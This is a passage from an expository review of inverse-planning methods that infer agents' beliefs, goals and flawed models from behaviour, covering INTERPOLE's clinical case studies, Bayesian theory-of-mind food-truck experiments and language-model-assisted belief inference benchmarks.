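| Recurrent network | none to compare | none to compare | 6.7 | 191.8 | 5.91 | 2.22 |
| True environment, then mean vectors | 42.7 | 83.2 | 47.9 | 125.4 | 6.34 | 3.80 |
| True environment, then rewards | 42.7 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 144.0 | 6.41 | 3.46 |
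| Environment and rewards by sampling | 26.1 | 84.9 | 2.1 | 62.8 | 5.42 | 3.12 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5.38 | 2.14 |

In BIAS, INTERPOLE correctly placed the boundary at about 90%, while the two-stage method with mean vectors placed it at about 70%. Both methods reproduced the doctor's tendency to stop after two negative results.

More data did not make the two-stage methods accurate. Their belief error in DIAG varied greatly from run to run (42.7, with a spread of 34.0), as one would expect with only 100 records. In BIAS, with 1,000 records, the spread fell to 3.0 but the error was 83.2, so the methods consistently inferred the wrong beliefs.

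INTERPOLE also inferred beliefs far more accurately in DIAG, where the doctor's model of the environment is correct. A two-stage method has to estimate the test's error rates from the results alone, without knowing which patients were ill. INTERPOLE can also use what the doctor does after each result, which is useful evidence about the error rates if she knows how accurate the test is.

INTERPOLE's belief error was about six times as large in BIAS as in DIAG, even though BIAS had more records. The observation terms' pull towards the true error rates would produce such a difference, because that pull disappears when the doctor's beliefs are correct. But the doctors also behave differently in the two simulations, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

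In BIAS, the recurrent network predicted when the doctor would stop about as well as INTERPOLE did. Its stopping-time error was 2.22, against 2.14 for INTERPOLE, a difference much smaller than the spread of either figure. But the network summarises a patient's history in a long list of numbers with no assigned meaning, so it contains no belief to inspect and no threshold to compare with 90%. Its high policy error suggests that it also misestimated how likely the doctor was to take particular actions.

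These results are impressive, but the simulations suit INTERPOLE. The simulated doctor updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, thinks in terms of the two states the analyst has listed, and follows a policy built from mean vectors, whereas real doctors may do none of these things.

*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) tested INTERPOLE on a simulated doctor who follows a different kind of rule, treating any patient who has had a positive result in the last three tests. Methods were scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a method rates the action as more likely on a random occasion when the doctor took it than on a random occasion when she did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. INTERPOLE scored 0.84, a recurrent network 0.98, and the paper's own decision-tree method 0.99.

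Part of the gap may come from ten irrelevant measurements in the simulated records, since Pace and colleagues also say their method handles many variables better. But a model of confidence in a diagnosis fits the doctor's rule poorly. She treats a patient with one positive result two tests ago and stops after one more negative, however many positives came before.

INTERPOLE could represent this rule if the analyst chose different states, such as the number of tests since the last positive. Hüyük and colleagues show in an appendix that their model can express decision trees, with a state for each stage of the decision. If the analyst lists only "ill" and "healthy", the model will represent the rule as depending on the doctor's confidence, because those states allow no other description.

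### Ordering scans for Alzheimer's disease

Hüyük and colleagues also applied INTERPOLE to real decisions from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, whose database contained 1,737 patients with visits six months apart. They removed visits without a score on a standard dementia scale and visits that came a year or more after the previous one. This left 1,626 patients, typically with three consecutive visits each.

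At every visit, the doctor decides whether to order an MRI scan. The possible states are normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. The doctor sees the patient's dementia score, which the researchers sorted into three categories. If there is a scan, the doctor also sees whether the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, is above average, average or below average. INTERPOLE fits one set of beliefs and boundaries to all the records, so "the doctor" is a composite of everyone whose decisions are in the data.

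The method traces each patient's history as a path through the triangle of beliefs. For one patient with normal functioning, the path stayed near the decision boundary after the first visit, and the doctor ordered scans about half the time. For another, the path moved from mild impairment towards dementia, and the doctor ordered a scan at every visit. A third patient had no scan at the first two visits, although a scan was likely under the model. After the scan at the third visit, impairment was almost certain. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that the doctor could have known this a year earlier.

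In this study, a diagnosis counts as "belated" if the doctor did not order a scan at a visit where, according to the model, ordering one was more likely than not, and a later scan raised the inferred belief in one diagnosis to at least 90%. By this definition, 6.5% of all patients and 9.3% of those over 75 had a belated diagnosis.

"Belated" is defined relative to what doctors in the same data usually did, rather than what would have been best for the patient, so it doesn't necessarily imply a fault. The first condition is also easy to meet by chance. If the model gives a scan a 60% probability, doctors behaving exactly as it predicts will omit the scan 40% of the time.

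Pace and colleagues made a stricter comparison with their decision trees, which do not represent beliefs about the disease. They counted a missing scan as anomalous only if their model had predicted a scan with at least 90% probability, and found that 6.7% of patients had such an omission followed by a later scan. The close agreement suggests the pattern is really in the records. It also means an analyst can find it without inferring anyone's beliefs.

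Beliefs are more useful for judging whether a scan was worth ordering. With a model of how the doctor updates her beliefs, an analyst can calculate what she would have concluded from a different result. For one patient, two scans barely changed the inferred belief, but the doctor had a good reason to order them because other results would have moved that belief sharply towards mild impairment.

Hüyük and colleagues estimate that 19% of the scans were uninformative, meaning that neither the actual result nor any other would have changed the belief much. Among patients who already had signs of impairment at their first visit, 26% were. The researchers suggest this may be because doctors monitor these patients more closely. The cut-off for a significant change depends on the average change across all scans, so some scans are likely to fall below it even if every scan is worth having.

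Some of the paper's breakdowns are unreliable. In one table, 7.2% of women and 6.0% of men had belated diagnoses, which would make women about half of the patients affected, but in another table women are only 39% of them. At least one table must be wrong if both tables are counts of patients.

Nobody recorded what the doctors believed, so the inferred beliefs can't be checked directly. The researchers could only check how well INTERPOLE predicts the scans. They report an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.61 for a recurrent network and between 0.51 and 0.54 for the other three methods. INTERPOLE is therefore almost as accurate as the network, but neither is much better than guessing.

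Later researchers obtained different figures. When Pace and colleagues tested INTERPOLE on the same task, it scored 0.44, worse than guessing. In *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (2023), Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues found that logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, scored 0.66 and a recurrent network could reach 0.72. They quoted both earlier scores for INTERPOLE and did not run it themselves.

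Modeling how beliefs change may add little to an explanation of these records. Deuschel and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each combination of the few recorded features at each visit, and these regressions scored 0.71, almost as high as the network. Adding age and sex raised the score of their own method from 0.72 to 0.76. INTERPOLE had neither, so if doctors order more scans for older patients with the same test results, INTERPOLE has to treat the difference as noise or build it into the inferred beliefs and boundaries.

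Pace and colleagues also object that INTERPOLE cannot represent a doctor who scans patients with mild impairment but stops once dementia is certain, as published guidelines recommend. This objection is too strong as stated. With two actions, a single straight line divides the triangle, and it could cut off the corner for mild impairment, leaving the other two corners together on the no-scan side. But the no-scan side would then have to include a patient who seemed equally likely to be healthy or to have dementia, and it would be strange for a doctor to stop looking for evidence in that case.

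### What the clinicians thought

Hüyük and colleagues asked nine clinicians from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China whether they found the explanations easy to understand. They told the clinicians nothing about INTERPOLE. For one question, they showed a patient's history as the latest measurements, as a full table of measurements, and as a path through the triangle of beliefs, and all nine clinicians preferred the path. For the other, they showed a table of inferred rewards and a picture of the decision boundary, and seven preferred the picture.

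For each question, the clinicians chose only which display most readily expressed a stated hypothesis. For the patient's history, the hypothesis was that the impairment became apparent only after the first MRI scan, and the clinicians were not asked whether this was true.

One of the clinicians said that the hypothesis was false, pointing out that MRI is not accurate enough to help much with the early diagnosis of dementia, and that international guidelines recommend it for ruling out other causes, including some that need surgery. The clinician thought that the patient's condition became apparent when the dementia score rose at month 24, and that a slight worsening had probably prompted the earlier scan. But the clinician still chose the path through the triangle as the best expression of the hypothesis, adding "I really like the triangles".

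This objection affects the whole analysis of the scans. If a doctor orders an MRI to check for a tumour, INTERPOLE has to attribute her decision to her beliefs about dementia, because none of the three states represents tumours. If the scan leaves those beliefs unchanged, INTERPOLE may count it as uninformative, even though she learned from it whether the patient has a tumour.

Another clinician questioned the states themselves, since normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia are stages on a continuum. The triangle also connects normal functioning directly to dementia, which could suggest that a patient might go straight from one to the other. This clinician found the picture the clearest of the three displays but noted that it contained the least data. A third clinician could not tell how the researchers had calculated the positions of the dots. Deuschel and colleagues similarly complain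 that INTERPOLE does not explain how a belief relates to earlier observations. The update formula gives this relation exactly, but a reader cannot follow it from the triangle alone.

Hüyük and colleagues claim only to describe "how an agent is effectively behaving", not to identify a doctor's real intentions. The beliefs they infer are beliefs in the weak sense that Bellot, Richens and Everitt use, which limits what a hospital should do with the results. If a doctor acts as if she believes the test misses 20% of ill patients, the hospital has good reason to ask her what she thinks the miss rate is, rather than tell her that she is wrong.

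INTERPOLE also assumes that every bias is an error in b₁, T or O, and that the agent otherwise follows Bayes' rule. Later work by the same group treats optimism as a separate quantity.

INTERPOLE also assumes that the analyst can see every action and observation that contributed to the agent's beliefs, which is why *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) describes beliefs about hidden states as easy to infer. The simulated doctor's records contained all her evidence, but a real doctor may also notice that a patient looks pale or has lost weight. If she declares the patient ill after a single positive result and the record omits what she saw, INTERPOLE has to explain her haste by a wrong error rate, a low threshold or chance.

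## False beliefs that come from not seeing everything

An observer can often see something that the agent cannot, so the agent may reason soundly from what it has seen and still end up with a false belief. For example, if Harold thought the library was open on Sunday because he had no way of knowing that it closes then, he only lacked information. The agent can also have evidence that the observer lacks, as when a doctor notices that a patient looks pale.

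Psychologists use the Sally–Anne test to find out whether children understand that other people can be wrong. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. A child who says "in the box" has given the marble's true location instead of the place where Sally believes it is. Baker and colleagues note that infants can infer a person's goal at about five months, but children don't reason robustly about beliefs until the age of four.

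*Theory of mind* is the ability to explain and predict people's actions from their beliefs and desires. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues developed *Bayesian theory of mind*, which models this ability as inverse planning. Their 2009 maze study dealt only with goals. In it, they sketched how an agent's beliefs would depend on what it sees of its surroundings and on its general knowledge, but they left the working model for later.

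### The food trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a hungry student who leaves his office to buy lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his office, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

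People who watched an animation of this walk judged that he liked the Mexican truck best and the Lebanese truck least. They also judged that he had set out believing the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot, although it was not on campus that day.

The model makes three assumptions about the student. He notices everything in his line of sight, he updates his beliefs correctly on what he sees, and he tends to choose the actions that best satisfy his desires given those beliefs. Every step has a small cost, so he does not wander about for no reason. For a single action, the observer's inference is:

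P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, V is what the student sees in it, B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after seeing it, D is his desires, and A is his action. From right to left, the factors are the observer's prior, what the student would see, what he would conclude from it, and what he would then do. The observer can therefore infer the student's beliefs partly from what was in view and partly from how he acted.

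We can use made-up numbers to work out how much a detour reveals. Suppose each step takes away 1 point, a Korean lunch is worth 40 points and a Mexican lunch 100, and he would never choose the Lebanese truck over the Korean one. The Korean truck is 5 steps away, and the corner where the far spot comes into view is 10 steps away. From that corner, the far spot is 5 steps further on and the Korean truck is 10 steps back.

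Going straight to the Korean truck earns the student 35 points. The detour earns 85 if the Mexican truck is there and 20 if it isn't, so it is worth making if he thinks the chance that the truck is there is above 23%, his decision boundary. If the corner were 4 steps further each way, the boundary would rise to 33%, so taking a longer detour is evidence of a stronger belief that the truck is there. In the 2011 study by Baker and colleagues, which introduced the task, people's ratings also depended on how far the student had to walk to see the hidden spot.

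The boundary also depends on his desires. If a Mexican lunch were worth only 60 points, he would have to be more than 60% sure before the shorter detour was worthwhile. A strong desire with a weak belief could therefore lead to the same detour as a mild preference with a confident belief. The model assigns a probability to every combination of desires and beliefs. In the 2011 version, each truck could have one of seven values, from −20 to 100, which makes 343 possible sets of desires before counting beliefs.

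The rest of the walk narrows these down. When the student passes the Korean truck, he must be hoping for one of the other two. When he sees the Lebanese truck and turns back, he must prefer Korean food to Lebanese, so he was hoping for the Mexican truck. He probably did not expect to find the Lebanese truck there when he set out, since he would have had little reason to go round the building for it.

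### How well the model matched people's judgments

In the first 2017 experiment, sixteen people from an MIT volunteer pool watched 78 animations, which differed in which trucks were present, how the buildings were arranged, where the student started and which way he went. The display showed what he could see at each step. Participants rated how much he liked each truck and how strongly he had believed at first that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The researchers left five animations out of the analysis because no combination of beliefs and desires could have made the student's path sensible.

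The second experiment reversed the task by asking 176 people recruited online to infer which food cart was in which of three places from a customer's path. Participants knew that he liked the Afghan cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian. He could see a cart only once it was in his line of sight, and the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. On one path he saw the north cart, went to look at the west one and came back to eat at the north one. People concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west. The Afghan cart must have been closed, or he would have eaten there, and if he had not yet found it, he would have gone on to look in the east.

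Baker and colleagues compared their full model with three simpler ones. In "True belief", the walker already knows where everything is. In "No cost", walking carries no penalty. "Motion cues" uses fitted weights to turn movements towards or away from each place directly into ratings, without representing a mind. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

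| Model | Desires, first experiment | Beliefs, first experiment | Cart locations, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True belief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No cost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The true-belief model, a state-based explanation, predicts desires moderately well because people usually walk towards what they like. But it doesn't predict beliefs at all, because it assumes the student always knows what is in the far spot. Under this assumption, the student in the story already knew the Lebanese truck was there, so the model can't explain his detour.

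Leaving out the student's belief also makes it harder to infer what he wants. A student who knew that the Mexican truck was absent would behave the same way whether he loved or hated Mexican food. Under the true-belief model, his path on such a day therefore gives no information about his taste for Mexican food, although people found his taste obvious.

The figure of −0.02 partly reflects the choice of animations. The researchers combined arrangements of trucks with paths in every way that made sense, so what was in the far spot had little to do with what the student seemed to expect. If he had usually been right about the far spot, the true-belief model would have done much better.

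The motion-cue model is harder to rule out, because it predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did. However, its predictions fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation within each, and it was the worst of the four models at predicting desires. It also needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, while the full model used the same principles in both. The case for the full model rests on how widely it applies, because the belief ratings from the first experiment alone don't favor it over the motion-cue model.

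The 2011 study reported similar figures (0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs), but it should not count as independent confirmation. It had the same number of animations and the same numbers of men and women, so the two papers very probably analyse the same data. The 2011 study also tested a model in which the student never updates his initial belief. This model's correlations were only 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs. It could explain a student's change of direction halfway only by assigning him very implausible initial beliefs.

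All these figures measure agreement with human observers rather than accuracy, because the student is a triangle on a screen and has no real beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may well plan efficiently when they walk to get food, so observers who assume efficient planning would usually be correct there. But observers may make the same assumption in areas where people plan badly, and a model that imitated these observers perfectly would then repeat their mistakes.

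### Scoring sentences about beliefs

The food-truck participants rated a fixed list of possibilities, but people normally describe beliefs in sentences such as "she thinks it might be in the kitchen". *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents LaBToM, a model that scores such sentences against an agent's behaviour.

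A language model first translates the sentence into a formal statement about probabilities. "The player believes there is a key in box 1" becomes the claim that the player gives this a probability of at least 75%. The threshold is 20% for "might" and 95% for "must". Inverse planning then works out which beliefs and goals would explain the player's actions. The score shows how strongly the evidence favours the sentence over its negation, so a sentence with no evidence either way gets 0.5.

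In the experiment, a player moves through a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be hidden in boxes. Forty-two people watched the player and wrote sentences about what it believed. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, then rated a selection of the sentences at several points in each of 20 mazes. One group rated sentences about the player's current beliefs and the other about its initial beliefs.

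In one maze, the player walks away from box 3, opens box 2, finds it empty and heads back towards box 3. At first, people thought it fairly likely that the player believed box 3 was empty. When the player turned back, people lowered their ratings for this statement, but they made a smaller cut to their ratings for the statement that the player had *initially* believed box 3 was empty. The player might have changed its mind, or might only have thought all along that box 2 was more promising. LaBToM's scores changed in the same way.

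Across all the mazes, LaBToM's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.76. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, reached at most 0.52, when given a written account of the player's moves and examples of human ratings. A version of LaBToM in which the player heads straight for the gem without planning to fetch keys reached 0.40, and one in which the player knows what is in every box reached 0.10.

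The true-belief version is equivalent to the model in an earlier paper by the same group, *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024). The player in that study was fully informed, and the model's correlation with people's ratings of belief sentences was 0.92. In the later study's mazes, the player was sometimes ignorant or wrongly confident. Adjusting the probability thresholds in the true-belief version's favour raised its correlation only to 0.12. Success with well-informed agents is therefore no evidence that a state-based explanation will work for agents who are ignorant or mistaken.

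### Letting a language model build the explanation

In all these studies, researchers specified in advance what the agent might want and believe. That is practical when there are three trucks or three boxes, but hard when someone is looking for a wine glass in a furnished flat.

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 600 questions about 134 videos of simulated people searching for things at home. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. In one question, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one inside? The right answer is yes, whether or not the cabinet contains a cupcake. The table shows the percentage of such questions that people and two systems answered correctly.

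| | Object is in the container (true belief) | Object is not there (false belief) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4V | 94.0 | 13.0 |
| BIP-ALM | 88.0 | 68.0 |

GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, did far worse than guessing when the person's belief was false. Jin and colleagues conclude that it confused the person's belief with the actual contents of the container. It did nearly as well as humans when the belief was true, so testing only those cases would have hidden the problem.

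BIP-ALM, the researchers' own method, turns the video and its written description into a list of facts, tracks where the person could still expect the object to be, and uses a small language model to estimate how likely each action would be for someone with a given goal and belief. It then uses inverse planning to compare the two answers. Over all question types, it scored 76.7%, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4V and 93.0% for people. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) raised the score to 81.3% by using a small, specially trained language model to steer a much larger one's estimates of how likely each action was.

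In BIP-ALM, people still decide which variables matter. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) leaves this decision to a language model as well. The language model reads the story, proposes the fewest variables that might answer the question, suggests a few possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The method then uses Bayes' rule to compute the answer. If the answer is too uncertain, the method adds a variable, such as the person's goal, or looks further back in the story.

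In one of the stories, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she begins to arrange them in a bouquet. AutoToM first estimates the probability that she believes the roses are fresh using a model that includes only the state of the roses, what she observes and what she believes, and gets 50%. AutoToM therefore adds her action and her goal to the model, so that arranging the roses counts as evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

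AutoToM averaged 80.9% accuracy across five sets of questions. GPT-4o, the language model it uses to make estimates, averaged 63.4% when it answered directly. AutoToM with hand-chosen variables averaged 82.7%, so automating that choice lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. But the rule for when to stop favors certainty and simplicity, so the method can settle on a wrong explanation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes misses a variable that matters.

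In LIRAS, a language model writes the rules of the environment and the description of the agent as code. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested it on the original food-truck animations in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. Its correlations with people's ratings were 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires, which matched the hand-built model on beliefs but not on desires. When OpenAI's o3 answered directly, its correlations were 0.52 for beliefs and 0.45 for desires.

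The researchers also let LIRAS write its code as usual but had the language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answer from that code without running the inverse planning. The correlation for beliefs fell to 0.03. Evidently, this model needed the explicit calculation as well as a correct description of the situation to infer beliefs accurately.

The language models in these comparisons date from 2023 to early 2025. Later models are much stronger, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do without inverse planning.

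### Evidence that the agent saw and misread

These methods let an agent be wrong about what it has not seen, but almost never about what it has seen. LaBToM rules out every state that conflicts with the player's observations. LIRAS requires anything the agent observes to be true in its updated belief. BIP-ALM updates the list of possible locations according to what the person could see. AutoToM is a partial exception because it uses a language model to estimate what someone would believe after seeing something, and that estimate could allow for a mistake. But none of the variables AutoToM can add describes how reliable the person thinks the evidence is.

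Agents in these tasks have little chance to misread what they see. A student who sees a Lebanese truck knows that it is Lebanese, and a player who opens a box knows whether it is empty. The 2011 food-truck model did include a 10% chance that a view would be ambiguous, as if the student had failed to notice something in plain sight. Even then, the student only misses evidence and never mistakes a Lebanese truck for a Mexican one.

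The doctor has seen every test result but gives the results the wrong weight. The student loses his false belief when he reaches the corner, but more test results would not correct the doctor's. On average, six in ten of an ill patient's tests come back positive. Using the true rates, six positives and four negatives lower the log-odds of "healthy" by 0.81, so a doctor who knew those rates and kept testing would eventually be certain that the patient was ill. Using her rates, the six positives subtract 4.16 and the four negatives add 4.39, so her belief moves slightly towards "healthy". If she kept testing for long enough, she would become convinced that the ill patient was well.

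This happens because she expects 80% positives from an ill patient and 40% from a healthy one, and the 60% she sees is slightly closer to 40% by the measure that governs her updating. Showing her more results would therefore not correct her belief. She needs to know the test's true miss rate, whereas the student only needs to see the far spot.

An analyst who assumes she updates correctly would put her confidence at 69% after two negative results, and would then have to explain why she stopped testing. The analyst could assume a lower standard of proof, as in the earlier state-based explanation. Or the analyst could keep the standard at 90% and change her initial belief, much as the food-truck model without updating changed the student's. If she had started out 80% sure that each patient was healthy, two negatives would bring her to exactly 90% by the true rates.

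The optimism wrongly attributed to the doctor fits her behaviour perfectly when patients have only negative results, but patients with only positive results would reveal the mistake. A doctor who began 80% sure that the patient was healthy and used the true rates would need nine positives in a row to be 90% sure of illness, but this doctor stops after four.

Inverse planning does not have to assume that an agent updates its beliefs correctly. INTERPOLE does not assume this, and the food-truck model could also drop the assumption if its students had reason to doubt what they saw.

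## Wrong models, faulty memory and narrow attention

The doctor's beliefs are distorted only by a wrong number for the test's miss rate, so telling her the true rate would correct them. This would not help a doctor who knows the rate but forgets some of the results, or one who never looks at them. All three might declare the same ill patient healthy, so anyone who wanted to help a doctor would have to know which of these problems she had.

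Researchers have developed separate inverse-planning methods for agents with wrong models, faulty memory or narrow attention. Each method assumes that the agent plans well given its flawed model, memory or attention, and attributes the agent's poor results to that one flaw.

### Believing in the wrong physics

The doctor is wrong about O, the reliability of what she sees. People can also be wrong about T, the effects of their actions, as when someone misjudges a stroke and hits a tennis ball into the net. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) proposed a way to infer what a person believes T to be from actions that look poor under the real T. It assumes the person sees the state perfectly, so only T can be wrong.

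Analysts usually learn T from records of what happened after each action, which gives the real T. The records show that the ball hit the net, but not that the player expected it to go over, so an analyst has to infer the expected outcome from the choice of stroke.

Reddy and colleagues do this through Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. They assume softmax choice with β = 1, and the values must satisfy the *soft Bellman equation*:

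Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

R is the reward for the step, and γ makes later rewards count for less. V(s′), the value of the next state, is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q over the actions available there.

The method looks for the Q and T that make the recorded actions most probable while keeping the two sides of the equation equal for every state and action. Without this constraint, it could explain any action by giving it a high Q, whatever T was. Because R is known, the constraint allows an action a high Q only if it leads to high reward under T. In practice, the method allows small violations but adds a penalty that grows with their squares.

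One task is not enough to identify T. If a player always steers towards the same target, we could explain every key press by supposing that the player expects that key to jump straight to the target. This explanation fails if the player also steers towards other targets, because the same key in the same square would have to lead to several places. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with known rewards and assume that the person believes in the same T in all of them. They also try restricting T to outcomes that some real action could produce, so that a player may confuse "left" with "down" but cannot expect to jump straight to the target.

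The first test used simulated users moving around a grid of 49 squares with four keys. One user had the keys mixed up in the same way everywhere, while another had them mixed up differently from square to square. The method inferred the users' beliefs about the keys more accurately when it had more targets to learn from, and the consistent mix-up was much easier to infer. In a second simulation, a user believed that each key set the speed of a moving point, but the keys changed its speed and the point kept drifting. This user swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. The method correctly inferred that the user's model had no inertia.

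The inferred T can also help an analyst infer what someone wants. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which used the real T, could not recover the goals of the user with the consistent mix-up. It succeeded once Reddy and colleagues supplied the T they had learned from other tasks. Learning T and the rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning them one after the other. This is unsurprising given a general impossibility proof, from which *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes that any method must either assume how people choose or learn it from further data.

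Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game about using three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task. Players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. According to the method, their actions would have been closer to optimal in a slower version of the game, where the forces are smaller.

Nobody knew what the players believed, so Reddy and colleagues tested the inferred physics by using it to help the players. For every key press, the software calculated where the player would have ended up in the slower game, then took the action that came closest to producing that result in the real one. This did not require knowing where the player wanted to land. With this help, players landed far more often and crashed far less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from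 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Without the help, they slightly agreed on average that they intuitively understood the physics (4.58), though hardly anyone agreed that they had avoided crashing (1.17).

The success of the help is weaker evidence about the players' beliefs than it looks. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would probably make the game easier for anybody. The players may have known how fast the spacecraft fell but been too slow to react. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who know the real physics may plan with a simpler version because the real physics is too demanding. The same slow physics fitted every player, as we would expect if they shared a human limitation rather than a mistaken belief. A comparison with help based on another slow physics would have been useful.

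### Foraging with the wrong numbers

The players could always see the spacecraft, but an animal looking for food usually has to guess where the food is. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) deals with agents that cannot see the state. The method's name reflects its central assumption that an animal takes the best actions according to its own understanding of the task, even if that understanding is wrong.

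In their simulated task, food appears and disappears at random in two boxes, and the colour shown on each box is an ambiguous clue to whether it contains food. The animal can wait, travel between the boxes or press a button to open one. Food earns 1 point and each press loses 0.3 points. The animal understands how the task works but has the wrong numbers for it. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05, while the animal believes the figures are 0.2 and 0.1.

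These errors bias the animal's belief by different amounts at different times. If we ignore the colours, the box has a 27% chance of containing food two steps after the animal empties it, but the animal believes the chance is 34%. After ten steps the chance is 67%, and the animal believes it is 65%. An animal that considered only the next press would press whenever it was more than 30% sure of food, so it might well press after two steps and lose on average. An analyst who saw that press and assumed the animal knew the true rates would have to conclude that pressing costs the animal less than 0.27.

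Wu and colleagues instead search for the rates, colour reliabilities and costs that would make the animal's actions most probable, given the colours and food it saw. They use expectation-maximisation, as INTERPOLE later did, but they keep the world's parameters separate from the animal's. The observed colours therefore don't bias the estimates of the animal's beliefs towards the true error rates, as they do in INTERPOLE.

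Unlike INTERPOLE, inverse rational control also infers rewards. Hüyük and colleagues left rewards out partly because the gradient is hard to compute. Wu and colleagues divide the belief about each box into a limited number of levels, so they can compute the gradient by solving a set of linear equations. They consider this realistic because an animal probably can't tell 70% confidence from 80%. The method works for two boxes, but each additional box multiplies the number of combinations of levels.

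After 5,000 steps, the inferred beliefs correlated strongly with the simulated animal's actual ones. The inferred numbers were close to the right ones, but the method overestimated how often the animal expected food to appear, how long it expected food to last, and how much it disliked pressing the button. The first two errors make pressing more attractive and the third makes it less attractive, so they largely cancel out. When Wu and colleagues simulated another animal with the inferred numbers, it pressed, travelled and waited about as often as the original. They expect more data to reduce the errors.

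In this task the analyst sees the same colours as the animal. With a real animal, much of the uncertainty arises in its own nervous system, where nobody can record what it perceived. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) extended the method to this case in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. They simulated an existing neuroscience task in which a "firefly" blinks briefly on the ground and the animal must steer to that spot and stop. The ground has no landmarks, so the animal can judge how far it has travelled only from how the ground seems to flow past.

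The analyst knows the animal's location but not where the animal believes it is, so the method generates many sequences of perceptions the animal could have had, computes the beliefs each would have produced, and averages over them. Kwon and colleagues also trained one neural network to act well under any set of assumptions about the task, so they did not have to solve a new planning problem for each candidate set. They accurately recovered the agent's assumptions and rewards from 500 simulated trials.

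But their version cannot represent the doctor's kind of mistake, because a single number determines both how noisy the animal's perceptions are and how noisy the animal thinks they are. An animal that trusted its eyes too much would have to be modeled either as having good eyesight or as making some other error.

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) applied inverse rational control to neural activity as well as behaviour, again in simulation. *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) later used the method to interpret how real monkeys steer with a joystick in the firefly task, and a 2024 conference paper by Pitkow and colleagues used it to study people with autism in a similar task. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* presents a related method, which estimates how a person's internal model of an experiment differs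 from the true one. With real subjects, researchers can no longer check the inferred values against the true ones, so they rely on the simulations for evidence that the method works.

### Memories that change afterwards

Inverse rational control allows an agent's model of its environment to be wrong but assumes that its memory is perfect. Zhu and colleagues instead assume that the agent knows exactly how its environment works, but that its memory of what it has seen and done may change.

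Suppose the doctor's colleague, who knows the test's true error rates, gets one positive and one negative result. The two cancel out, so the colleague is 50% sure that the patient is healthy. If the colleague then forgets the positive result, that figure should rise to 60%, although nobody has done another test. Forgetting changes the belief retroactively by removing evidence that had already gone into it.

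The usual one-step update can't produce this change, because its inputs don't include which earlier results the agent has forgotten. A doctor who has done no tests is also 50% sure that the patient is healthy, but has nothing to forget. Two agents with the same belief can therefore differ in how their beliefs are likely to change, and a belief no longer contains everything relevant about the past.

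Zhu and colleagues therefore track the agent's whole remembered history. At each step, a memory model adds the latest observation and action to this history and may alter anything already in it. The agent then recomputes its belief from the beginning by applying Bayes' rule to the remembered history as if it were accurate. A number θ measures how bad the memory is.

They tested this in a T-maze, a classic test of working memory. The agent starts in a corridor with a room at the bottom that contains an object, such as a ball. To earn the reward, it has to go to the arm at the top of the T that contains the same object, and it earns more if it is quick. At every step, the agent forgets each remembered sighting of the object with probability θ.

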